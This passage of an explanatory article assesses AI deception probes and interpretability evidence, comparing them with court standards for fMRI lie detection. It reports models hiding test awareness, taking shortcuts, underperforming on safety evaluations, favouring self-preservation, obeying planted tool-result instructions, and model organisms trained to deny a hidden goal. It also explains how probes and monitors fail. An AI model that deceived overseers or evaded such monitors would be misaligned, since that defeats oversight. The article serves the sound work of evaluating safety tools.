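The developer's probe may have this problem because its training data came from a model that researchers had told to lie. That instruction is in the prompt, and an untrained network would also carry traces of its words. If a probe on an untrained copy also caught 80% of the lies with as few false alarms, the reviewer would know that the score didn't depend on anything the model had learned about deception. The check takes little compute, since twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% significance level. Other baselines can be used too. For example, randomising only some layers shows whether those layers contribute anything.

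Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, then drew 100 dictionary entries at random from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each entry, then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the entry. The more accurate these judgments were, the higher the label scored.

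In many settings, the labels from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, and the gap was narrower for larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word in a trained model's input with a new random vector, and the scores fell close to chance. The metric can therefore detect the absence of structure, but it often cannot distinguish structure already in the text from structure the model learned.

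Entries from random models did, however, tend to respond to only one word or a handful, while entries from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues do not argue that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and they tested only one model family. Their result still removes one common argument for a feature, which is that its label scores well. An entry that responds only to the word "lie" could score very well under the label "lying" in a network that has never learned what a lie is.

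### Whether the direction deserves its label

To test a label, researchers need cases where the labelled property is present without its most likely substitute, or the reverse. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found such a case for lying. They had Llama-3.3-70B and three other models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. In the hardest lies in their benchmark, a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question after earlier showing that it knew. When the researchers added characters who deny knowledge they have, the resulting direction ranked these lies better.

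The improvement came from detecting denials of knowledge rather than lies. Of Llama's 139 lies in this set, 125 were such denials, so checking whether a reply contained one was enough to rank the replies well. That check has an AUROC of 0.916, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie ranks above a randomly chosen honest answer (0.5 is guessing). The researchers therefore kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They also scored 1,000 random directions of length one on these replies to see how well a direction can do by luck. Luck alone may score well above 0.5 here because the sample is small and the lies and honest answers concern different questions.

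With the wording fixed, every direction built from characters scored within the middle 95% of random directions at Llama's middle layer. One of the character-based directions flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether it was true or false. For this kind of lie, the label "deception" was wrong, and "denies knowing something" would have been better. On Mistral, one of the other models, one character-based direction scored above the random range.

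The researchers also built a direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Its label, "knowledge", is better supported but still uncertain, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time without looking inside the model.

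Whether a probe's label is accurate also depends on how researchers train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, each from a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The wording of the pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes did, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. A standard pair produced a probe that scored 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, so it tended to rank the honest answers as more deceptive. Two teams using different instructions could therefore each report a "deception direction" but have measured different things.

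### Removing and adding a direction

Evidence that a model uses information has to come from an intervention. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a method called amnesic probing. They removed from the model's activations whatever a linear probe could use to recover a property, such as a word's part of speech, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could recover a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

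For the developer's probe, with d as its direction scaled to length one, a full test would go as follows.

1. Remove d from the activations. Then train a new probe to confirm that the information has gone, since other directions may hold copies of it.
2. Rerun the prompts on which the model lied, and count how often it still lies.
3. Repeat with random directions, moving each activation by the same distance, |h·d|. Simply removing a random direction would not be a fair comparison. In n dimensions it typically accounts for only about 1/√n of the activation's length, so its removal changes almost nothing and makes d look special.
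4. Add αd instead, which researchers call steering, at strengths chosen in advance. Check whether the model lies more, and whether random directions of the same size have the same effect.
5. Give the altered model ordinary tasks. A damaged model may lie less only because it no longer says much that makes sense.

Random directions are the least demanding comparison, and a direction with a rival label is often more informative. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a steering experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that tested what makes a model more alert to signs that it is in a test. Adding features related to scheming raised this alertness, as one might predict of a model that behaves well only under observation. Adding features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised it by a similar amount.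 Researchers who tried only the scheming features would have seen the predicted effect and might have taken it as support for the label. The researchers also discarded settings in which the model wrote invalid code in more than 10% of examples, a kind of side effect that step 5 would catch.

### How interventions mislead

Changing part of a model can leave its behaviour the same even when the model uses that part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal numbers A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets A to 0, the output stays correct because B still copies X, so A looks unused. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which shows that the output depends on A. Large models contain many such duplicates. Researchers have removed components they had identified as important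 and seen others compensate. So if a developer removes a deception direction and the model keeps lying, the direction may still be part of how it lies.

The opposite error is stranger, because an intervention can change behaviour exactly as predicted by way of a route the model never takes. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023, and three numbers are enough to reproduce it. Suppose an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the model computes

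output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The output equals x, and all of it comes from the third number. Suppose we run the model with x = 1, measure how much of the direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 the activation contains, which is 1/√2, and copy that amount into a run with x = 0. The activation changes from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, as if the input had been 1.

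The direction d does not carry the input to the output, although this result is a complete success by the usual standard and would lead a researcher to conclude that it does. The direction combines a number that has information about the input but no effect on the output with a second number that affects the output but is always zero in normal operation. A probe along d would also read x perfectly, so the probe and the intervention would agree and both would mislead. A researcher can catch the error by examining the parts of d separately and checking whether the part that affects the output ever varies without intervention.

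### Anthropic's test of evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used an intervention as evidence about its own models' safety. The concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave after release. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

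In February, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. During the audit, its researchers had found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. One of their tools was the natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into a written description and the other rebuilds the activation from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers corroborated the findings with other methods.

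These readings did not show whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. To find out, Anthropic inhibited the internal representations associated with that awareness and ran its automated behavioural audits again. The results could count against two claims. The claim that the model's good conduct in tests is an act predicts a broad and substantial rise in bad behaviour once the model no longer recognises the test, while the claim that awareness makes no difference predicts no rise.

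The result fell in between. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's blog post on the system card, quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. This counts against the claim that awareness makes no difference. Anthropic offered two explanations: the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appeared in the tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt. The experiment could not separate these, though thezvi remarks that doing so should not be very hard. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active when real users attempt misuse.

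The limited effects elsewhere are harder to interpret. They count against the claim that good conduct is an act only if the intervention suppressed awareness, and by thezvi's account it made the model talk less about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its model organism, a model trained to have a known trait, signals evaluation awareness with a marker in its output. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, while adding directions to its activations worked less well. A reviewer who reads that suppressing awareness had little effect on behavior should ask how much awareness remained.

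Anthropic ran the test again on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An unofficial summary by hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports much the same pattern, in which cooperation with misuse increased and the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. In the later Claude Opus 4.7, suppression raised deception by more than it had in earlier models. That result is more troubling for a safety case, because deception is harder to explain as a by-product of a weaker ability to recognise misuse.

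Other researchers have also made a prediction of this kind and seen it fail. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival, and asked whether they were hiding this tendency because they recognised the test. If so, removing the evaluation-awareness direction should have raised the rate, but it did not in either model tested. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, only 0.8% of the original responses contained words that indicated awareness, so there may have been little to suppress. Strengthening the direction raised that figure to 5.2% and cut the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. This is evidence for the effect claim, because it shows that adding awareness can change this model's behaviour, but it does not show that awareness was shaping the original answers.

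Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 relies more on internal readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model makes. This is a claim that the model uses the awareness in making that choice, and a judge that reviews readings cannot establish it without an intervention. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

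A test that altered only the prompt suggests that the change could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. This test also added awareness, whereas Anthropic's removed it, so the two do not measure quite the same thing.

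## Known error rate: what a probe's accuracy does and does not tell a reviewer

A probe can measure the property it is named for and still be wrong too often to rely on. *Daubert* directs judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate, but papers on deception probes often report an AUROC instead, which measures only how well the probe ranks lies above honest answers. The number of honest statements the probe would flag and the number of lies it would miss depend on the chosen threshold.

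Suppose a probe scores 2% of honest answers above every lie and the other 98% below every lie. Its AUROC is high, at 0.98, but it catches no lies if the developer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, because the threshold then has to be above every lie's score. Raising that limit to slightly more than 2% would let the probe catch them all.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and used a judge model to compare the agents' reports with what they had done. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a second model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it flagged 7 of the 37 transcripts that contained false claims. It flagged 21 at the 2% threshold and all 37 at 5%.

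AUROC is a reasonable measure for some research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to study how distinctly models represent different kinds of lie, and leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial also typically report a figure of this kind, but rarely report how many of the "high-risk" flags are right.

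### Threshold, population and unit

To set a probe's threshold at a 1% false positive rate, researchers run the probe on statements they take to be honest and choose a score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 such statements, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The researchers then measure sensitivity, the share of known lies that score above the threshold. If they report "95% sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate", they chose the 1% and measured the 95%.

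When a test set has fewer than 100 honest answers, a single false alarm puts the false-alarm rate above 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore does not report sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate for its smallest test sets. On a larger pool of new deception data, its five probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 and caught only 2% to 8% of the deceptive cases.

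Researchers can also fix a detector's sensitivity and then measure its false positive rate, as Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did for sensitivities from 60% to 99% in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. When they trained a detector on one dataset and used it on another, the false positive rate could rise to levels they call impractical.

A probe's false positive rate holds only for the population that supplied the honest examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could predict if an agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read in a tool result. Gao set one probe's threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10% of cases, but on new cases the rate was 18.7%.

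The error rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into a single case, as a stress test for systems that retry tasks. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the probe always flags either all ten attempts or none, the chance stays at 5%. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the planted instructions at least once. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the plan was to have at least 40 such cases.

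Zhang and colleagues count catches per transcript but false alarms per turn. Runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn means that about 15% of honest transcripts of that length will contain a false alarm. At 5% per turn, the rate at which the probe caught everything, about 56% will.

### Apollo's linear probe

The best-known study of this kind is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the training, the researchers presented simple factual statements as if the model had said them. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend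 to be a deceptive one. The researchers left out the end of each statement, so the probe might be given "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the sentence true or false. The probe therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the activations.

The tests were more realistic than the training data and included role-play, deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, and an insider-trading scenario. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the last of these, in which the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or lie. Nobody tells it to lie, which makes the scenario a better test than most. Smith and colleagues still doubt that a model acting out an elaborate role is deceiving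 anyone in the sense that matters for safety. Chughtai had also worked on the Apollo study.

The Apollo researchers averaged the probe's scores over the words of each reply and set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The results looked very strong. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites a sensitivity of at least 96% at the 1% threshold. But the Alpaca requests gave the model no reason to lie, so a reviewer cannot infer from the 1% rate how often the probe would flag an honest trading bot.

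Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tried to reproduce the results. They matched the reported performance only when they copied an apparent mistake in the released code. The method called for averaging the token scores within each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceeded it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. When they corrected this, sensitivity on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

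The mistake matters because long replies supply most of the tokens. Suppose 20 of 1,000 honest replies are ten tokens long and score high on every token, while the other 980 are 200 tokens long and score low. The short replies make up 2% of the replies but only 0.1% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can flag all 20. Something like this probably happened here, since sensitivity fell after the correction, which implies that the corrected threshold was higher. The AUROC would not have revealed the problem, because moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking. Apollo's researchers had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the sensitivity.

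*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about what such probes detect. The researchers ran eight earlier probes, including Apollo's, through three tests in which a probe that detects truth should give the opposite result from one that detects a likely substitute for it. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

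Newer probes are considerably better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained larger probes, some of which read many layers and tokens at once, on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. On long agent tasks with a hidden harmful goal, the best reached an AUROC of 0.987. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent caught more of the harmful steps than the text monitors in the comparison. But the researchers set the thresholds for that rate on the same harmless steps used for the test, so the 1% was guaranteed and doesn't measure false alarms on other tasks. They name false positives as a possible obstacle to real use.

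### When deception is rare

Suppose a developer runs a probe with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate on a million transcripts, and one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.9%) are right. People who hear "95% sensitivity" tend to expect a far higher share because they overlook how rare the deceptive transcripts are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

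The probe may still be useful. It narrows a million transcripts to about ten thousand and keeps 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, which greatly helps a team that has time to read ten thousand. But a developer that shut down a customer's agent at every flag would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

The share of flags that are correct also changes sharply with the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well monitors predict unethical actions before a model takes them, reports this share on the assumption that 8% of cases are bad. It takes the 8% from the rate of malicious requests by users and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At that base rate, 89% of the flags from the probe in the table would be correct. In the invented results for the developer's deception probe, 800 of 801 flags were correct, but half the test answers were lies. A safety case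 that reported that share without the base rate would badly mislead its readers.

### When the probe flags nothing

The developer's safety case relies on the absence of flags, so the reviewer needs to know how likely an unflagged transcript is to be deceptive. If the reviewer starts by assuming a 10% chance that a transcript is deceptive, then 1,000 transcripts would include about 100 deceptive and 900 honest ones. With a 1% false positive rate, the probe leaves 891 of the honest transcripts unflagged. If its sensitivity is 95%, it misses 5 of the deceptive ones, so the chance that an unflagged transcript is deceptive is 5/896, or about 0.6%.

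| Sensitivity | Deceptive transcripts missed, out of 100 | Chance that an unflagged transcript is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Apollo's role-play test, as first reported) | 4 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 80% (the developer's probe) | 20 | 2.2% |
| 73.2% (Apollo's role-play test, corrected) | 26.8 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |

At 50% sensitivity, the absence of a flag only about halves the reviewer's initial 10% risk estimate. The correction to Apollo's threshold multiplies the remaining risk by more than six. The false positive rate hardly matters here. Raising it from 1% to 5% in the second row changes the remaining risk only from 0.56% to 0.58%. A developer who advertises a very low false positive rate is therefore describing how reliable the probe's flags are, but the safety case depends on how many lies the probe misses.

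Sensitivity is also the harder of the two to measure. Honest answers to ordinary questions are plentiful, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Until they have such examples, any sensitivity figure in a safety case will have been measured on other kinds of lies.

### What a small sample can support

Suppose the developer finds 60 known lies and the probe catches every one. A probe that misses 5% of such lies would still do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The perfect score therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after n independent known lies without a miss, the largest miss rate that remains plausible at this level is

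1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. The probe that caught all 37 of Zhang and colleagues' false reports could therefore have a true sensitivity of about 92%. To support a claim of 99%, a developer needs 299 known lies without a miss.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. Gao's procedure uses only thresholds that hold the false positive rate below its limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of 5%, this requires at least 59 independent honest cases. One of Gao's four settings had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. A reader who saw only that there were zero false alarms might take this for a perfect record. The developer observed one false alarm in 1,000 honest answers, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5%, about five times the observed rate.

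These bounds assume independent trials, and repeated readings of one model are seldom independent. Running the probe sixty times on the same lie would give nearly the same result each time and add almost no evidence about its error rate. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the numerical precision, or the number of prompts processed at once, altered fewer than one verdict in a thousand when the probe read the prompt.

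Different lies told in the same scenario share much of their wording and context, so they also provide less evidence than the same number of independent lies. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 60 lies came from six scenarios of ten lies each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 11 independent lies. The miss rate could then plausibly be as high as 24%.

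The developer's 500 unflagged transcripts have the same weakness. Suppose the model did deceive in 50 of them. If the probe had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all 50 would be 0.2⁵⁰, about 1 in 10³⁵, and the reviewer could treat the lack of flags as proof that the model had not deceived that often. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the probe cannot detect this model's kind of lie at all, the chance of missing all 50 is at least 20%, and another 500 transcripts would not bring it below 20%.

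*Telling FIBS* gives an example of such a shared cause. The researchers trained a model organism to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. When the system prompt marked the user as a business customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When it marked the user as a free customer, the probe caught 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-customer role, may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. An auditor who tested only as a free customer could have collected thousands of negative readings and learned almost nothing about the model's business-customer role.

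### What "known or potential" requires

*Daubert* sets no maximum error rate. The word "potential" suggests that a judge may consider an estimate when nobody has measured the rate in actual use, and Magistrate Judge Pham left open that possibility in *Semrau*. But an estimate needs some basis. *More on Semrau* points out that the error rate of an unstandardised test is hard to establish. It also commends the appeals court for recognising that a test which sorts people into liars and truth-tellers needs two figures to describe its accuracy. Laken's 6% was disputed because it was unclear which of the two figures it was.

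A deception probe's potential error rate is best given as a range. If the developer can defend only the claim that the probe's sensitivity to unprompted lies is between 50% and 95%, then, on the assumptions above, an unflagged transcript has between a 0.6% and a 5% chance of being deceptive. A reviewer can use that range, but would be wrong to use the 0.6% alone just because it came from the best laboratory test.

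The acceptable error rate for a probe depends on its use. A probe is worthless for every purpose only when it flags lies and honest answers equally often, as Laken's second scan nearly did. A probe with a 30% false positive rate could still help a team decide which transcripts to read first, but that rate would be intolerable if each flag shut down a customer's service. A fixed limit on false positives would also be easy to meet without improving the probe, since a developer can reach any rate it likes by raising the threshold and missing more lies.

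A reviewer can instead work backwards from the decision. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance of deception at 10% and will rely on the probe not flagging a transcript only if that brings the chance below 1%. With a 1% false positive rate, the probe needs a sensitivity of at least 91%. To show this at the 95% confidence level, the developer must test the probe on at least 32 independent known lies if it catches them all, and on more if it misses any. The lies would have to be of the kind the reviewer is worried about, but those the developer used all came from a model that researchers had told to lie.

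## From the laboratory to real use: brain scans and deception probes

A probe's detection rate on lies that a model was instructed to tell may not hold for lies that the model tells for its own reasons. This is a question of ecological validity, or whether laboratory results carry over to real use. Doubts about ecological validity were a major reason the court excluded the brain scans in *Semrau*. Brain researchers have faced this problem since 2001, and probe developers are now running into many of the same difficulties.

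### Instructed lies and real ones

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), another chapter of the manual for federal judges, counts between twenty and thirty peer-reviewed papers that link patterns of brain activity to deception. With at least one exception, the volunteers lied because an experimenter told them to. In one series of studies, undergraduates viewed playing cards in the scanner and had to deny seeing a particular card. The legal scholar Michael Pardo, whom the guide cites, argues that such studies do not detect lying, because the volunteers are only doing as instructed. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* similarly observes that a volunteer under instruction never has to decide whether to tell the truth or gain something by lying. If part of the brain activity during a real lie comes from making that decision, an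 instructed lie will lack that activity.

The exception is a 2009 study by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton. They paid volunteers for correctly predicting coin flips and let them report their own successes, so anyone could cheat. The volunteers chose freely whether to lie, but the researchers could not tell which individual reports were lies. AI researchers face the same trade-off, since the lies that matter most are usually the hardest to label.

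The stakes in these experiments are also low, since a volunteer can lose only part of the payment. *Deceptively simple* replies that low stakes do not make an experiment unrealistic, because most everyday lies are unplanned and matter little. That is fair for everyday lies, but Semrau faced prison. The article also notes that researchers disagree about whether high stakes make liars try harder and succeed more often, or make them nervous and easier to detect. A court therefore could not account for the stakes just by subtracting a few points from the laboratory accuracy.

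Some lie detection research has also relied on narrow groups of participants. One company that sold fMRI lie detection seems to have based its method on four healthy, right-handed male undergraduates. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* tested 32 people aged 18 to 26 with an optical form of brain imaging. The method could pick out people who lied infrequently but not those who lied often.

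Deception probes have a version of each problem.

| | fMRI lie detection | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Why subjects lie in studies | Experimenters tell them to. | Researchers prompt or train the model to lie. |
| What subjects risk | A smaller payment, where a defendant risks prison. | Unclear, because nobody knows what a model wants, if anything. |
| Ground truth in real use | Only the suspect knows. | It depends on beliefs and aims that nobody can observe directly. |
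| Tested population | Mostly young, healthy volunteers. | Often short factual answers, where the safety case concerns code, email and customer service. |

### Moriarty's proposal

Moriarty wants courts to explicitly require ecological validity. Anyone offering brain imaging for a non-medical purpose such as lie detection would have to prove that it works in the real world, or the evidence would fail Rule 702. The reason is that a technique can do well on the Daubert factors without being reliable. Researchers may have tested it, published it and reported an error rate even though every study was small, few had been repeated, and each laboratory used its own method. For medical scans, Moriarty would have judges look for a consensus among doctors instead.

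Lie detection with fMRI would not meet this requirement today. Studies are still small, and many report results only for groups of subjects. The few that tried to classify individuals generally claim accuracy of 75% to 90%, but the National Academies found that nobody had independently replicated any research team's findings. The most encouraging study Moriarty cites is a blind comparison from 2016, in which fMRI was significantly more likely than the polygraph to detect deception, but the paper still concluded that the "jury remains out" on forensic use. The guide found no reported attempt to bring such evidence to court since 2012.

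Moriarty takes seriously the objection that courts already rely on worse evidence. Deborah Denno, a law professor, argues that brain imaging, however imperfect, improves on psychiatrists' opinions. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument for fingerprints, comparing them with lying witnesses and grainy surveillance photos. Moriarty answers that courts once trusted comparisons of hair and bullet lead too, and both turned out to be badly flawed. For lie detection, the objection also assumes that a scan beats a juror's own judgement, and nobody can know that until someone has tested the scan on real lies.

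It is less clear what would count as proof. The National Academies doubt that an experiment can be both ethical and realistic, since researchers cannot credibly threaten a volunteer with jail. Moriarty hopes for large trials, but a large trial of harmless lies would solve only the sample size problem. A strict version of the rule could therefore keep fMRI lie detection out of court indefinitely, even if no one shows that it fails.

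AI researchers can do far more to their subjects. Their trouble starts earlier, with deciding whether the subject lied.

### What makes an output a lie

Smith and colleagues argue that labelling an output as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and that researchers can rarely establish either. They borrow a comparison from animal behaviour, in which a stick insect fools predators with its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closest to the opossum. A model that reasons about how its evaluators will react is closer to the poker player, and is the greater worry for a reviewer because it could defeat ordinary tests. A probe validated on trained responses like those in the Alice example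 may not detect this kind of deliberate deception.

Role-play creates a second ambiguity. In one test from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

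Probes have trouble here too. von Klinski and colleagues had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. The right verdict on a false statement that the character believes is debatable, so a developer that uses such a probe should at least say which verdict it intends.

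A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always got it to drop the MASK characters. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen sincere. Many benchmarks label an answer a lie because the model gave a different answer elsewhere, and that inference fails if the model's belief changed in between.

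People often infer beliefs from behaviour, but they usually have some idea of what the other party wants. If a dog that likes food walks past a full bowl, it probably hasn't noticed the bowl. A model's beliefs and wants are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. A chatbot also does little except talk, so there are few actions to check its words against.

One way to make the problem smaller is to look for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, and to set aside why it makes them. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

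- The conversation clearly shows it, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model says it with high probability once the researchers remove whatever was pressing it to say otherwise.
- The model could have done well in its training only by learning it.

This avoids the question of intent but still requires deciding what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that when a model is role-playing, or a prompt has changed its beliefs, it is as hard to tell whether a statement is a knowing falsehood as whether it is deceptive.

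Another approach uses the model's written reasoning to label its responses as deceptive or honest. If a model writes that it will hide something and then hides it, there is little doubt that it was being deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning, so it cannot show that a probe detects those cases. This is a serious limit, because a reviewer who could rely on the written reasoning would have much less need for a probe.

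### Model organisms with verified beliefs

The most thorough attempt to avoid these problems uses model organisms. Researchers train a model to have a secret and deny it, so they should know which of its denials are lies. But training a model to say something false may teach it to say so without changing what it believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In 23% of tests, one of them, trained to believe that the user was a woman, assumed that the user was a man.

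Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own. They wrote a system prompt describing a secret, such as knowing the user's gender or underperforming at mathematics, and collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small edits to keep these examples consistent with the secret, and the researchers then trained the original model on the edited examples without the prompt. Their main check on belief was to discard responses whose reasoning gave no clear sign of it.

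They also checked whether the belief affected behaviour in situations outside the training data. One model was asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. It reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. Across such tests, the gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a memorised denial, but it does not prove that the belief is active each time a model denies it.

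The researchers tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. One is Apollo's linear probe. Another, called Did-You-Lie, reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third asks unrelated yes/no questions and measures how strongly the model leans towards each answer. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance.

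| Detector | Lies the model was prompted to tell | Lies the model was trained to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

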